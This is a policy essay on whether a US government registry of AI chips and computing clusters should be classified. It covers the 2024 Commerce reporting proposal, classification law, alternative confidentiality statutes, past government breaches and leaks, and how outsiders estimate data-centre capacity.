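# Should National Records of AI Computing Power Be Classified?

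## What a compute registry records and what classifying it would change

A compute registry is a government record of who holds large stocks of AI chips, where those chips are and how much computing power, or "compute", they have. No country appears to run a full registry. The United States drafted rules for something close to one in 2024, and other governments collect some of the information it would contain. The European Union's data-centre database, for example, gathers mainly energy and water figures. Much of the evidence on how to guard a compute registry therefore has to come from related cases.

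Any government that built a registry would have to decide who may read it, and classification is the strictest option. A government classifies information by marking it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its disclosure would damage national security. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is an official finding, after a background check, that they can be trusted with secrets.

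### Chips, clusters and the reasons for counting them

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of that arithmetic. A single chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers link tens of thousands of them into a computing cluster, a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one task, usually in one data centre. During training, the chips have to swap results after every small step. On slow links, such as ordinary office cabling, most of them would sit idle, and they could not work together as a cluster.

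Governments want to count AI chips partly because chips are easier to count than algorithms or expertise. They come out of a few factories, cost tens of thousands of dollars each and, in quantity, need a large building with a very large power supply. Governments also want to count them because they matter. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June that computing power was likely to decide the AI competition between the United States and China, ahead of talent, capital, energy and data. Even if that ranking is wrong, a defence ministry would have reason to want the figures.

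The case for secrecy depends partly on who uses the registry. Besides defence ministries, an export-control office might use it to check whether chips bought by one company have ended up at another, and a safety regulator might use it to see who could train a very capable model before anyone has done so. A defence ministry could work with a secret registry, but a safety regulator would eventually have to show figures to outside auditors, state officials or a court, which secrecy would make harder.

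### The US proposal of September 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published draft rules in September 2024, titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Bureau runs US export controls and also surveys the industries that supply the armed forces, and it drafted the reporting requirement as one of those surveys. For defence purposes, it wanted to know how many US companies had the hardware to develop powerful models, whether military suppliers could rely on those models, and how well the companies guarded them.

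A training run of more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) would have triggered a report. So would acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with networking above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cloud company with such a cluster would have had to report even if it rented out the chips and trained no models itself.

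A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would complete 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum; at 40 per cent of it, the same run takes 29 days. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip when the Bureau was drafting the threshold, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so it would take roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic the same chip has twice the rating, and 50,000 would be enough. The Bureau ruled out the higher figures that chip makers quote for "sparse" calculations, in which the hardware skips multiplications by zero, but it did not specify the number format. A registry meant for comparing sites would need to specify one.

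Each quarter, a company over either threshold would have e-mailed the Bureau a notice of its activities, including any planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything further. After one full report, it would have filed only changes. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

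The Bureau put the number of companies over the thresholds at "between zero and 15", expected that number to grow, and estimated that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It had already sent a mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes this survey as a pilot. The department presumably now holds some of this information.

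A full registry would cover more than the 2024 papers did. The table compares the fields the registry would hold with the executive order and the draft rule.

| Field | What an entry would hold | In the 2023 order or the 2024 draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The company that owns or runs the cluster | Yes, as the party that reports |
| Site | The location of the data centre | Yes, in the order |
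| Chip type and count | Which chips, and how many | No, though capacity depends on both |
| Capacity | Maximum operations per second | Yes, in the order |
| Serial numbers | The identity of each chip, for tracing diverted ones | No |
| Security measures | Physical guarding and cyber defences | Yes, for training and for finished models |
| Customers | Who rents the computing | No |

The introduction to the Bureau's draft rule repeated the order's demand for cluster locations and capacity, but the rule itself, oddly, did not require the Bureau to ask where chips were. It committed the Bureau to asking about only four topics: training activity, the ownership and protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the results of adversarial testing, and other matters of safety or national security. The Bureau could have asked about clusters too, and probably would have, but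 the draft guaranteed only a record of models.

Officials also cannot treat the fields as separate secrets. A site's capacity is its number of chips multiplied by the rating of each, and manufacturers publish the ratings. If a government released a site's capacity and chip type but withheld the chip count, anyone could calculate the count by dividing the capacity by the rating.

### Confidential, but not classified

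The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it, but did not propose to classify it. Companies' reports would have come under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for the national defence. That section forbids publishing or disclosing what companies report unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. This kind of legal duty on officials not to disclose information, even though it is unclassified, is usually called statutory confidentiality.

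This is only weak evidence that the Bureau had considered the question and decided the data did not need classifying. The confidentiality came from an existing survey programme, which treats answers from every industry as business confidential. The Bureau also asked outsiders how to store the data, so it had not settled the question. Still, the design plainly assumed unclassified handling, at least at the start, since companies would have sent their quarterly notices to an ordinary departmental e-mail address.

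President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a sharp turn in policy from governing AI's risks to removing obstacles to innovation. The Bureau of Industry and Security appears never to have finished its rule or formally withdrawn it. In February 2026 a tracker of federal rules still listed it as a proposal, with no final version. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the data but left in place the Defense Production Act, which the Bureau had cited as its authority to collect it, and a later administration could try again under that law.

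### The bills of 2026

In early December 2026, members of Congress were considering three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable models). None would clearly create a compute registry.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the figure of 10^26 operations as its definition of a frontier model. It would create a public registry of developers. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), "large" developers would have to register, meaning those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that they would have to tell the Commerce Department who ultimately owns them. These requirements depend on the computing a developer has used, so a company could own a million chips,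 rent them all out and never appear in the registry.

Under the July bill, developers could redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The department would have to set up a secure way to submit outside assessments, with protection for trade secrets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive some of the reports. Classification would make this sharing very awkward, since their staff would need clearances.

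Representative Lori Trahan has since revised that bill, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. MONITOR would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, while SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. The comparison mentions no duty to report clusters under any of the three. In their announcement of SAFE, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, but do not mention chips. Summaries this short can easily omit a reporting clause, so it remains unclear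 whether any of the bills would require such reports and how the reported figures would be protected.

One provision of SAFE would make some kind of compute record hard to avoid. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, a Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, hold companies to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most measurable of those inputs, and officials would have to measure it to enforce a limit on it.

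Some earlier bills dealt more directly with hardware. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) defined a "covered data center" using the same threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits per second instead of the 300 the Bureau had proposed. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would have officials draft proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing.

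### Four choices about one copy

A government that did create the record would have four broad choices:

- Publish it, so that anyone can read it.
- Keep it confidential by statute. Officials can use it in their work but may not disclose it. In the United States such a file would normally count as controlled unclassified information: information that is not classified but that law or policy requires the government to handle with restrictions.
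- Classify it, if the record meets the legal test. Readers then need clearances, and the file needs approved rooms and computers.
- Split it, with different rules for different fields. National totals might be public, figures for single sites confidential by statute, and security measures classified.

Some proposals would make related figures public. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, argues that data-centre operators should be fully open about their electricity and water needs so that localities can make informed decisions. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, a briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a bill under which two federal agencies would post operators' annual electricity and water reports online, with penalties of up to $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report. Neither measure covers chips, but electricity use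 is a fair guide to how much hardware a building holds, so a government that classified its compute registry could still end up publishing a rough version of the same information.

Splitting the registry so that only a national total is public can still reveal individual companies' figures when few companies report. If only two companies are over the threshold, either can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. With fifteen companies, working out a rival's figure is harder, but the total still reveals a good deal if one company owns half the chips.

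Classifying a national compute registry would by itself restrict only the government's copy of the information. The operator would still have its own inventory, the chip maker its sales ledger and the county its building permits. Classification would change who inside government could open the file, which computers could store it, whom officials could share it with and what punishment they risked for disclosing it. A county planner who wanted to know how many chips were in a local building could still ask the operator, and the operator could still answer, but a federal official who had read the same number in the classified file could not confirm it.

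## Whether the law allows these records to be classified

US law would let an official classify a good part of a compute registry, but it would do little to stop the reporting companies from publishing the same figures. The rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The full text is in *Classified National Security Information* (2009), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification across the federal government.

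Any president can replace the 2009 order by signing a new one, but none appears to have done so. In an August 2026 post, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, ISOO's director still described the 2009 order as the source of the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information.

### The four conditions

An official may classify information only if it meets four conditions. Suppose a company reports one cluster to the Commerce Department, giving the company's name, the site's address, the chip type and count (say 120,000), the capacity, the physical security and cyber defences, and the main customers.

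Whoever classifies a record must have the authority to do so. The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials designated by the president have that authority and can delegate it in writing. A companion order of December 2009 let the Secretary of Commerce classify information up to Secret. An analyst who receives a company's report does not have this authority, but the Secretary would not have to read every report. A senior official would approve a classification guide that lists each item to be classified, at what level, why and until when. Analysts would then copy the guide's markings onto each report. A guide for the registry might need only seven lines, one for each field, but a mistake in one line would recur in every report.

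The government must also own or control the information, have produced it, or have had someone produce it. The company's report is a less clear case because the company compiled it from its own records. But the company wrote it because the department demanded it, which arguably makes it information "produced for" the government, and officials decide who in government may read it once it is on file. Because the order does not define control, a lawyer could argue that a figure held in confidence for a company is not the government's to classify, though that argument would probably fail. A table that the department made itself, ranking sites by vulnerability, would clearly meet the condition.

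The order's subject-matter requirement is the easiest to meet. A compute registry fits at least two of the eight listed categories: "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of installations and infrastructure. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in its 2024 draft that makers of military vehicles, signals-intelligence equipment and cyber defences were coming to rely on AI models. An official could use that reasoning to connect the chips to national security. Figures that an allied government supplies in confidence fall under a separate category, and the order presumes that their unauthorised disclosure would do damage.

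For everything else, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Damage means harm to the national defence or foreign relations of the United States, so a company's lost market share does not count. Ordinary damage justifies a Confidential classification, serious damage justifies Secret, and "exceptionally grave" damage justifies Top Secret.

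Some fields in the sample report would be much easier to classify than others. An official could easily describe the damage from releasing the site's defences, because an attacker who knew which network gateway was unguarded would target it. Describing the damage from releasing the address would be much harder, since the building is enormous and anyone can drive past it. For the chip count, the official might write that a rival state could use it to estimate how soon an American company would finish its next model. That is a description of damage, but whether the damage could reasonably be expected depends on what the rival already knows. The customer list might be harmless if it names three banks, but quite sensitive if it names an intelligence agency.

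This condition is weaker than it looks because the official must be able to describe the damage but does not have to write the reasoning down at the time. The marking on the document need only cite one of the eight categories, although a careful agency would put the reasoning in the guide.

The order also encourages officials to keep the classified part of a document small. They must mark which portions are classified and which are not, and if the classified portion is minor, they must put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. Under these rules, the sample report would probably become an unclassified document with a classified annex on security.

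### Doubts, motives and compilations

Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs classifying. If they doubt only the level, they must choose the lower one. Reasonable people disagree about the harm of disclosing a field like the chip count, so under this rule it ought to be left unclassified.

The doubt rule has not prevented overclassification, which means classifying information that fails the legal test, or marking it too high or for too long. This is partly because the order gives nobody a right to enforce the rule in court. Judges can consider the issue only indirectly, through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Act's exemption for secrets covers only records that are "in fact properly classified" under the executive order, as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press'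 *Exemption 1*. A newspaper that sued for the registry could therefore make a judge consider whether Commerce had followed the rules, though judges usually defer to an agency's sworn account of the damage that disclosure would cause.

Whatever the subject, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that needs no protection. If the registry showed that 20,000 chips licensed for a buyer in Malaysia had never arrived, the export-control office could not classify the entry because it looked bad. It also could not classify a cloud company's capacity as a favour to keep competitors from learning it. But if releasing an embarrassing entry would also be dangerous, officials may lawfully classify it because of the danger, and it would be very hard to prove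 that they acted to avoid embarrassment instead. On paper, at least, officials who knowingly or negligently classify improperly face the same range of sanctions under the order as those who leak, from a reprimand to dismissal.

Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the four conditions and that the separate items do not reveal. For example, the registry might hold unclassified entries for fifteen sites. Combined with grid data, those entries might show that nine of the sites depend on the same few transmission lines. An official could classify that finding, and the combined file containing it, while leaving every entry unclassified.

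The compilation rule complicates publishing national totals while protecting only facility-level data (figures for one named site), because under the rule a compilation can be more secret than its parts. It is unclear whether a simple sum counts as a "relationship" between the figures in it. A total that anyone could reach by adding up public entries plainly would not qualify. If the total came from confidential reports, an official might be able to classify it without the compilation rule, by treating it as new information that the government had produced.

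### Time limits and challenges

The official who classifies a record must also set a date or event that ends the classification, such as the closure of the cluster. The default is ten years if the official cannot settle on an earlier date, and the normal maximum is 25. The exceptions to that maximum are for human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, so they do not apply to records of chips.

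Even ten years is a long time to keep this kind of record classified. Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, the P100, ran at roughly a fiftieth of the speed of the H100, so a foreign analyst would learn little about American computing in 2026 from a 2016 inventory. Anyone who summarises several classified documents must also carry forward the latest expiry date among them. If companies updated a registry each quarter, every new report would push back that date, so the current edition would never expire, though old editions would still expire on schedule.

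Officials who start with an unclassified registry can still classify its records later, within limits. Once someone has requested a record under the Freedom of Information Act, officials may classify it only document by document, with the agency head or a very senior deputy personally involved or directing the work. They may do so only if the government has not already released the information. A government that was unsure could therefore keep the records confidential at first and classify them later, but it could not count on making a published table secret again.

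Authorised holders of classified information, meaning people with clearances and a work-related need for it, may challenge a marking they think is wrong. ISOO's text of the order bars retaliation against them and lets them appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials. This process is open only to authorised holders, so a company with no cleared staff could not use it to contest the classification of a report it had written itself.

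The company would have to ask for a declassification review instead. According to Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*, some procedures are open to any US person. This route is slow. Under the August 2026 appeal procedures (ISOO, 2026), an agency has one year to make a first decision and 180 days to answer an internal appeal, after which the requester can go to the panel. ISOO reported that month that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. The new procedures let the panel send a neglected request back to the agency for another full year, so a company could wait more than two years for a first answer about its own chip count.

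### What the company may still do with its own figures

The company's own inventory stays unclassified because the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and the inventory existed before the government asked for a report. Engineers could still read it without clearances, and the chief executive could tell investors the chip count.

Federal contracts complicate this somewhat. The order's sanctions apply to contractors, licensees and grantees as well as officials, and many large AI companies sell to the government. A contractor must protect any classified document it receives, so if Commerce sent back a classified assessment of the site's weaknesses, the company could not publish it. The company could still publish what it already knew, although an employee with a clearance who had also seen the number in the classified assessment might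 sensibly decline to discuss that number.

The Espionage Act, the main criminal law on leaking defence secrets, can apply to people with no connection to the government. It protects information "relating to the national defense", whether or not anyone has marked it as classified. Courts have read it narrowly where the facts were never secret. In 1945 a federal appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had collected material on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, catalogues and conversations with people in the business, because the armed services had made no effort to keep that material secret. Under this reasoning, a company that advertises its chip count would be in a strong position, more so than one that had kept the figure quiet at the government's request.

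Congress has directly restricted privately held information in two other fields. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to make energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though the writer had used public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data to the 1954 Act, so the order's time limits don't apply to it, nor does the order's rule against classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need.

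Invention secrecy orders are narrower. If a defence agency considers a patent application dangerous to publish, the patent office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. An inventor who wilfully breaks it risks two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes. Officials could use this law to keep secret a new way of linking chips, if its inventor applied for a patent, but not a list of how many chips a company owns.

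Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to stop companies from disclosing true facts about their own hardware. Courts would review that law strictly under the First Amendment.

The executive branch can restrict some disclosures through contracts, as in the White House's November order, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). McAfee (2026) reports in *'Nothing to see here'* that contractors must tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their dealings with the executive branch, and must obey its instructions about withholding communications it considers privileged. Those that refuse can lose their contracts. The order might cover a contractor's correspondence with Commerce about the registry, but it would not obviously cover information about the chips themselves, and a company with no federal business could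 ignore it.

These difficulties don't arise when the government creates the information itself. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a broad June 2026 order on AI and cyber defence, the White House directed the National Security Agency and several departments to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The test results would belong to the government from the start.

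Britain has a similar gap. Most of what British officials write or receive is automatically OFFICIAL, the lowest of three levels, so a British registry would carry a marking from its first day. Officials would only have to decide whether to raise parts of it to SECRET. The marking does not determine whether a leak is a crime. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, prosecutors must generally show that a disclosure was damaging and concerned a protected field such as defence, and the maximum sentence is two years. The Act mainly binds public servants and government contractors, so a data-centre company could publish its own figures in Britain too. The National Security Act 2023 applies to everyone and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, but its offence of disclosing protected information requires a link to a foreign power.

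### Protection without classification

Several American laws keep business information from the public without classifying it. The table sets five of them beside classification.

| Protection | Who may see the record | Penalty for disclosure | Duration | Effect on information requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Cleared people who need it for their work | Discipline or dismissal; up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act | Ten years by default, normally 25 at most | Exempt if properly classified |
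| Section 705(d), Defense Production Act | Officials; others only if the president finds that withholding harms the national defence | Up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine | No fixed end | Officials can withhold it, at least as confidential business information |
| Export-control confidentiality, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h) | Officials; committees of Congress on request; others if the Secretary of Commerce finds release in the national interest | Up to a year in prison and dismissal, under the general law on business secrets | No fixed end | Exempt |
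| Protected critical infrastructure information | Federal, state and local officials who protect infrastructure | For federal staff, up to a year in prison and dismissal | While the information still qualifies | Exempt from federal, state and local requests |
| Critical electric infrastructure information | Officials; outsiders who show a need and sign a non-disclosure agreement | Discipline for federal staff | Five years, renewable | Exempt from federal, state and local requests |
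| Controlled unclassified information | Anyone with a lawful government purpose | Set by the law behind the marking; otherwise discipline | Until the agency lifts the controls | None from the marking alone |

Most of these protections keep records from a journalist or competitor who requests them about as well as classification would. Classification adds background checks, approved computers and the threat of a much longer prison sentence.

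Two of the five are a poor fit. Protected critical infrastructure information is a Homeland Security programme for facts that companies volunteer, so it would not cover a registry that compelled them to report. A company could use it to volunteer details of its defences, but the government could not then use those details against it in a civil lawsuit without its consent, which would be a drawback for a regulator. Critical electric infrastructure information protects facts about the power grid. It might cover the engineering drawings of a data centre's substation, but it does not cover the chips inside the data centre.

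The confidentiality provisions of export-control law would suit a registry meant to trace chips sold abroad. They cover what companies submit under the law's reporting rules, as well as licence applications and evidence from investigations. It is less clear that the same law would let the Commerce Department demand reports on a cluster in Ohio whose chips will never leave the country.

Controlled unclassified information is mainly a set of common handling rules. They would determine, for example, which computers could hold a file that section 705(d) protected. ISOO kept the existing guidance on these rules in effect in 2026. An official cannot refuse a request for records solely because they carry this marking, so a registry with no other protection would rely on the ordinary exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

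That leaves section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which the Bureau chose in 2024. Its weakness is that it is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions of the Act that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them. Section 705 contains both the power to demand the reports and the promise to keep them confidential, so the two would lapse together.

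The Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A government funding bill moved the expiry to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and the president signed it in early September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). A separate House bill would renew the Act until September 2031. It cleared committee by 41 votes to none in April but had no companion bill in the Senate by August (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

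The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, first from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. If it lapsed again, reports already on file would not immediately become public. The general law on business secrets would still make it a crime for officials to disclose them, and the trade-secrets exemption would still apply. But companies would have reason to worry about answering the next survey frankly. Congress could remove the problem by giving the registry its own permanent confidentiality clause.

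### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission guards its register

The United States already has a national register of dangerous items in private hands. Since 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the National Source Tracking System, which covers the more dangerous of the sealed radioactive sources that hospitals use to treat cancer and companies use to sterilise equipment or inspect welds. Each entry lists the source's maker, model, serial number, radioactive material and strength, and the licensee that has it. A licensee that makes, transfers, receives or disposes of a source must report it by the end of the next business day. Every January it must also check the register against what it has.

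A thief could put some of these sources in a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, so a list of their locations is sensitive. The Commission treats the register as sensitive unclassified information and closes it to the public. Licensees can see only their own entries, and state regulators, who license most of the users, can see the entries for their own states. If the register had been classified, state inspectors and staff at more than a thousand hospitals and companies would have needed clearances just to keep their own entries up to date.

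The comparison has limits. The main danger with a radioactive source is theft, which is not a realistic risk for a cluster of 120,000 chips. A foreign intelligence service would care far more about America's total computing power than about its total stock of cobalt-60. Still, the Commission's register is evidence that the government can track individual dangerous items by serial number across many private owners without classifying the list.

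The Commission has also dealt with the private-ownership problem. Its rules require licensees to restrict access to their own security plans, and a licensee that does not can face a fine or lose its licence. The Commission can impose that duty because nobody may hold one of these sources without a licence. An American company needs no licence to own AI chips in the United States, so the Commerce Department cannot impose a similar duty through licensing.

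## What classification would and would not keep from foreign spies

US officials could lawfully classify much of a compute registry. Whether they should do so depends partly on how well classified systems protect information and partly on how much of the registry a foreign intelligence service could work out without stealing it.

### The case for classifying the registry

The main security argument for classification is that a complete registry would give an adversary information it would otherwise have to gather itself. A foreign service that wants to steal an American model first has to find out which cluster holds it and how the operator guards that cluster. With a list of every site and its defences, the service could compare every target in the country and pick the weakest. A saboteur could use the same list to find the few sites whose loss would do the most harm.

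Smugglers would want the serial numbers, because they could use a copy of the file to see which chips officials could trace and which had never been registered.

The figures would also be more reliable and complete than anything an outsider could compile, because companies would be required by law to report them and the list would include obscure sites that outside analysts often miss.

Classification would make the file harder to get. The government keeps classified files on networks with no direct connection to the public internet, so a hacker abroad cannot reach them by e-mailing an official an infected attachment. A foreign service might have to recruit someone with access to the file, which clearances and the heavier prison terms for leaking would make slow and risky.

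People who argue for tighter secrecy around AI infrastructure have mostly wanted to protect models and buildings rather than government records. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading AI labs "treat security as an afterthought", and warned that China would steal their most important work. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI made a similar case about data centres in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), describing an attack costing about $20,000 that they thought could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. They redacted the method from the public version.

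Neither work proposes classifying a list of chips. But the Harrises set a useful precedent by telling the public that data centres were vulnerable and redacting only how to exploit the weakness. Their example supports classifying a site's defences more than it supports classifying its address.

### Three breaches of unclassified systems

Under the 2024 draft rule, the Commerce Department would have held the American records. Hackers have broken into the department's unclassified computers or e-mail at least three times since 2006.

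The 2006 attack hit the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that later drafted the rule. On the morning of 13 July, one of its senior officials could not log in. Jarrell (2007), in *Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that the department's staff then found that one of the bureau's computers had been trying to connect to another, and to two suspicious internet addresses, after its user had gone home. Staff found three infected machines that day and 33 by mid-August. The attackers had come in over the internet, through software flaws that had no patch yet. Staff searched eight months of firewall logs but did not find the date of the first infection.

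Jarrell, who managed the department's infrastructure protection programme, testified that the bureau had no evidence of losing data. But one infected computer had apparently been preparing files to send out when staff isolated it. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Insecurity* (2009), James Langevin, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that intruders can copy data without anyone noticing a loss. The bureau had files worth copying. Schneier noted in *Bureau of Industry and Security Hacked* that makers of encryption hardware had to give it detailed designs to get an export licence.

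Langevin also rejected the argument that the attack was less serious because the servers were unclassified. He said that information officials later classify may first appear on an unclassified network. This could easily happen with a registry if companies sent their reports by ordinary e-mail and officials classified them on arrival.

The bureau's acting head, Mark Foulon, concluded in an e-mail that internet access was "a vulnerability that we cannot mitigate", according to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department*. The bureau cut its business computers off from the internet. That isolation is a large part of what a classified network offers, and the bureau got it without classifying anything.

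In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to network-management software. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that federal agencies used that software widely. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed a breach "in one of our bureaus" (Tong and Sebenius 2020). Reuters identified the bureau as the agency that sets internet and telecommunications policy. Unnamed sources in KSL's *Sources*, a version of the Reuters story, said hackers had monitored staff e-mail there for months.

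It is unclear what the hackers took from Commerce. Investigators have published more about the Treasury, where they took over an administrator's account in July 2020 and may have had access to every treasury.gov address until October. Even there, the user of that account could not say whether the hackers had stolen anything, according to Gizmodo's *The SolarWinds Hack Was More Humiliating for the Government Than We Thought*.

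In 2023 a Chinese group that had obtained a Microsoft signing key used it to forge login tokens, which identify users to Microsoft's e-mail service. The group read the mail of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, whose department was restricting chip sales to China. It also got into several hundred other people's accounts and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. State Department staff discovered the breach after about a month. In 2024 the federal Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and still did not know how the group had got the key.

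Two of these three breaches exposed e-mail, which is how companies would have sent the Bureau their quarterly notices under the 2024 draft.

### Three leaks from classified systems

The best-known losses from classified systems were caused by people who were allowed to use them. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had a clearance and a valid login to the military's Secret-level network. In 2010 she copied hundreds of thousands of battlefield reports and about 250,000 diplomatic cables, some of them onto a rewritable CD, and sent them to WikiLeaks.

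In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor in Hawaii, used his technical access to gather Top Secret files on surveillance, far more than his job required, and gave many of them to journalists. The House Intelligence Committee later said he had taken 1.5 million documents, a figure his supporters dispute.

Jack Teixeira was a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and early 2023 he shared Top Secret intelligence, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with an online chat group. He started by typing out what he had read and later posted photographs of documents. His supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

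All three had passed background checks and knew that leaking was a crime. They were also fairly junior, and they could read a great deal on their work networks that had nothing to do with their jobs.

### Hackers, insiders and a very small file

In these six cases, hackers reached the unclassified systems remotely, while the classified losses required an insider. We would expect this pattern if isolating a network works, so it is modest evidence that moving the registry to a classified network would stop remote hacking, the kind of theft Commerce has suffered most visibly.

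These cases cannot show whether classified or unclassified systems lose more. The three insiders became famous because other people published what they took. A spy who passes documents to a foreign service can go unnoticed for much longer. Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than twenty years before he was caught. Many thefts from unclassified systems probably go unnoticed too.

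Hackers can sometimes reach isolated networks too. In 2008, malicious code on a flash drive spread through classified and unclassified military networks after someone plugged the drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive.

A compute registry would also be tiny compared with these leaks. If it covered 200 sites with seven fields each, it would have 1,400 entries, and someone could e-mail it as one small spreadsheet. An insider could also copy the most valuable rows by hand, much as Teixeira did with his first leaks, and guards looking for large downloads would see nothing unusual.

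How many people can read a registry might therefore matter more than whether it is classified. A Secret registry on a network with hundreds of thousands of users and no further restrictions could be more exposed to insiders than an unclassified copy on an isolated computer with thirty authorised readers. Classifying that copy and keeping the same thirty readers would make it safer still, though it is hard to say by how much.

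A spy who failed to steal the government's copy could try the operators' own inventories, which classification would not protect. But breaking into fifteen companies takes more work than breaking into one department, which is a reason to guard the combined file more closely than any single company's entry.

### What outsiders can already work out

Much of what a registry would record about large sites is already visible in satellite images or public files. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, runs a public database built from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, the database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

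The researchers usually start from a news story or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the data centres because the buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

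An AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Observers can also estimate its power use from the cooling, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives this as a key reason large sites are hard to hide.

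The researchers estimate a site's power by counting the cooling units, measuring their fans and applying a formula based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling for one Google building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit for the building listed a water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts.

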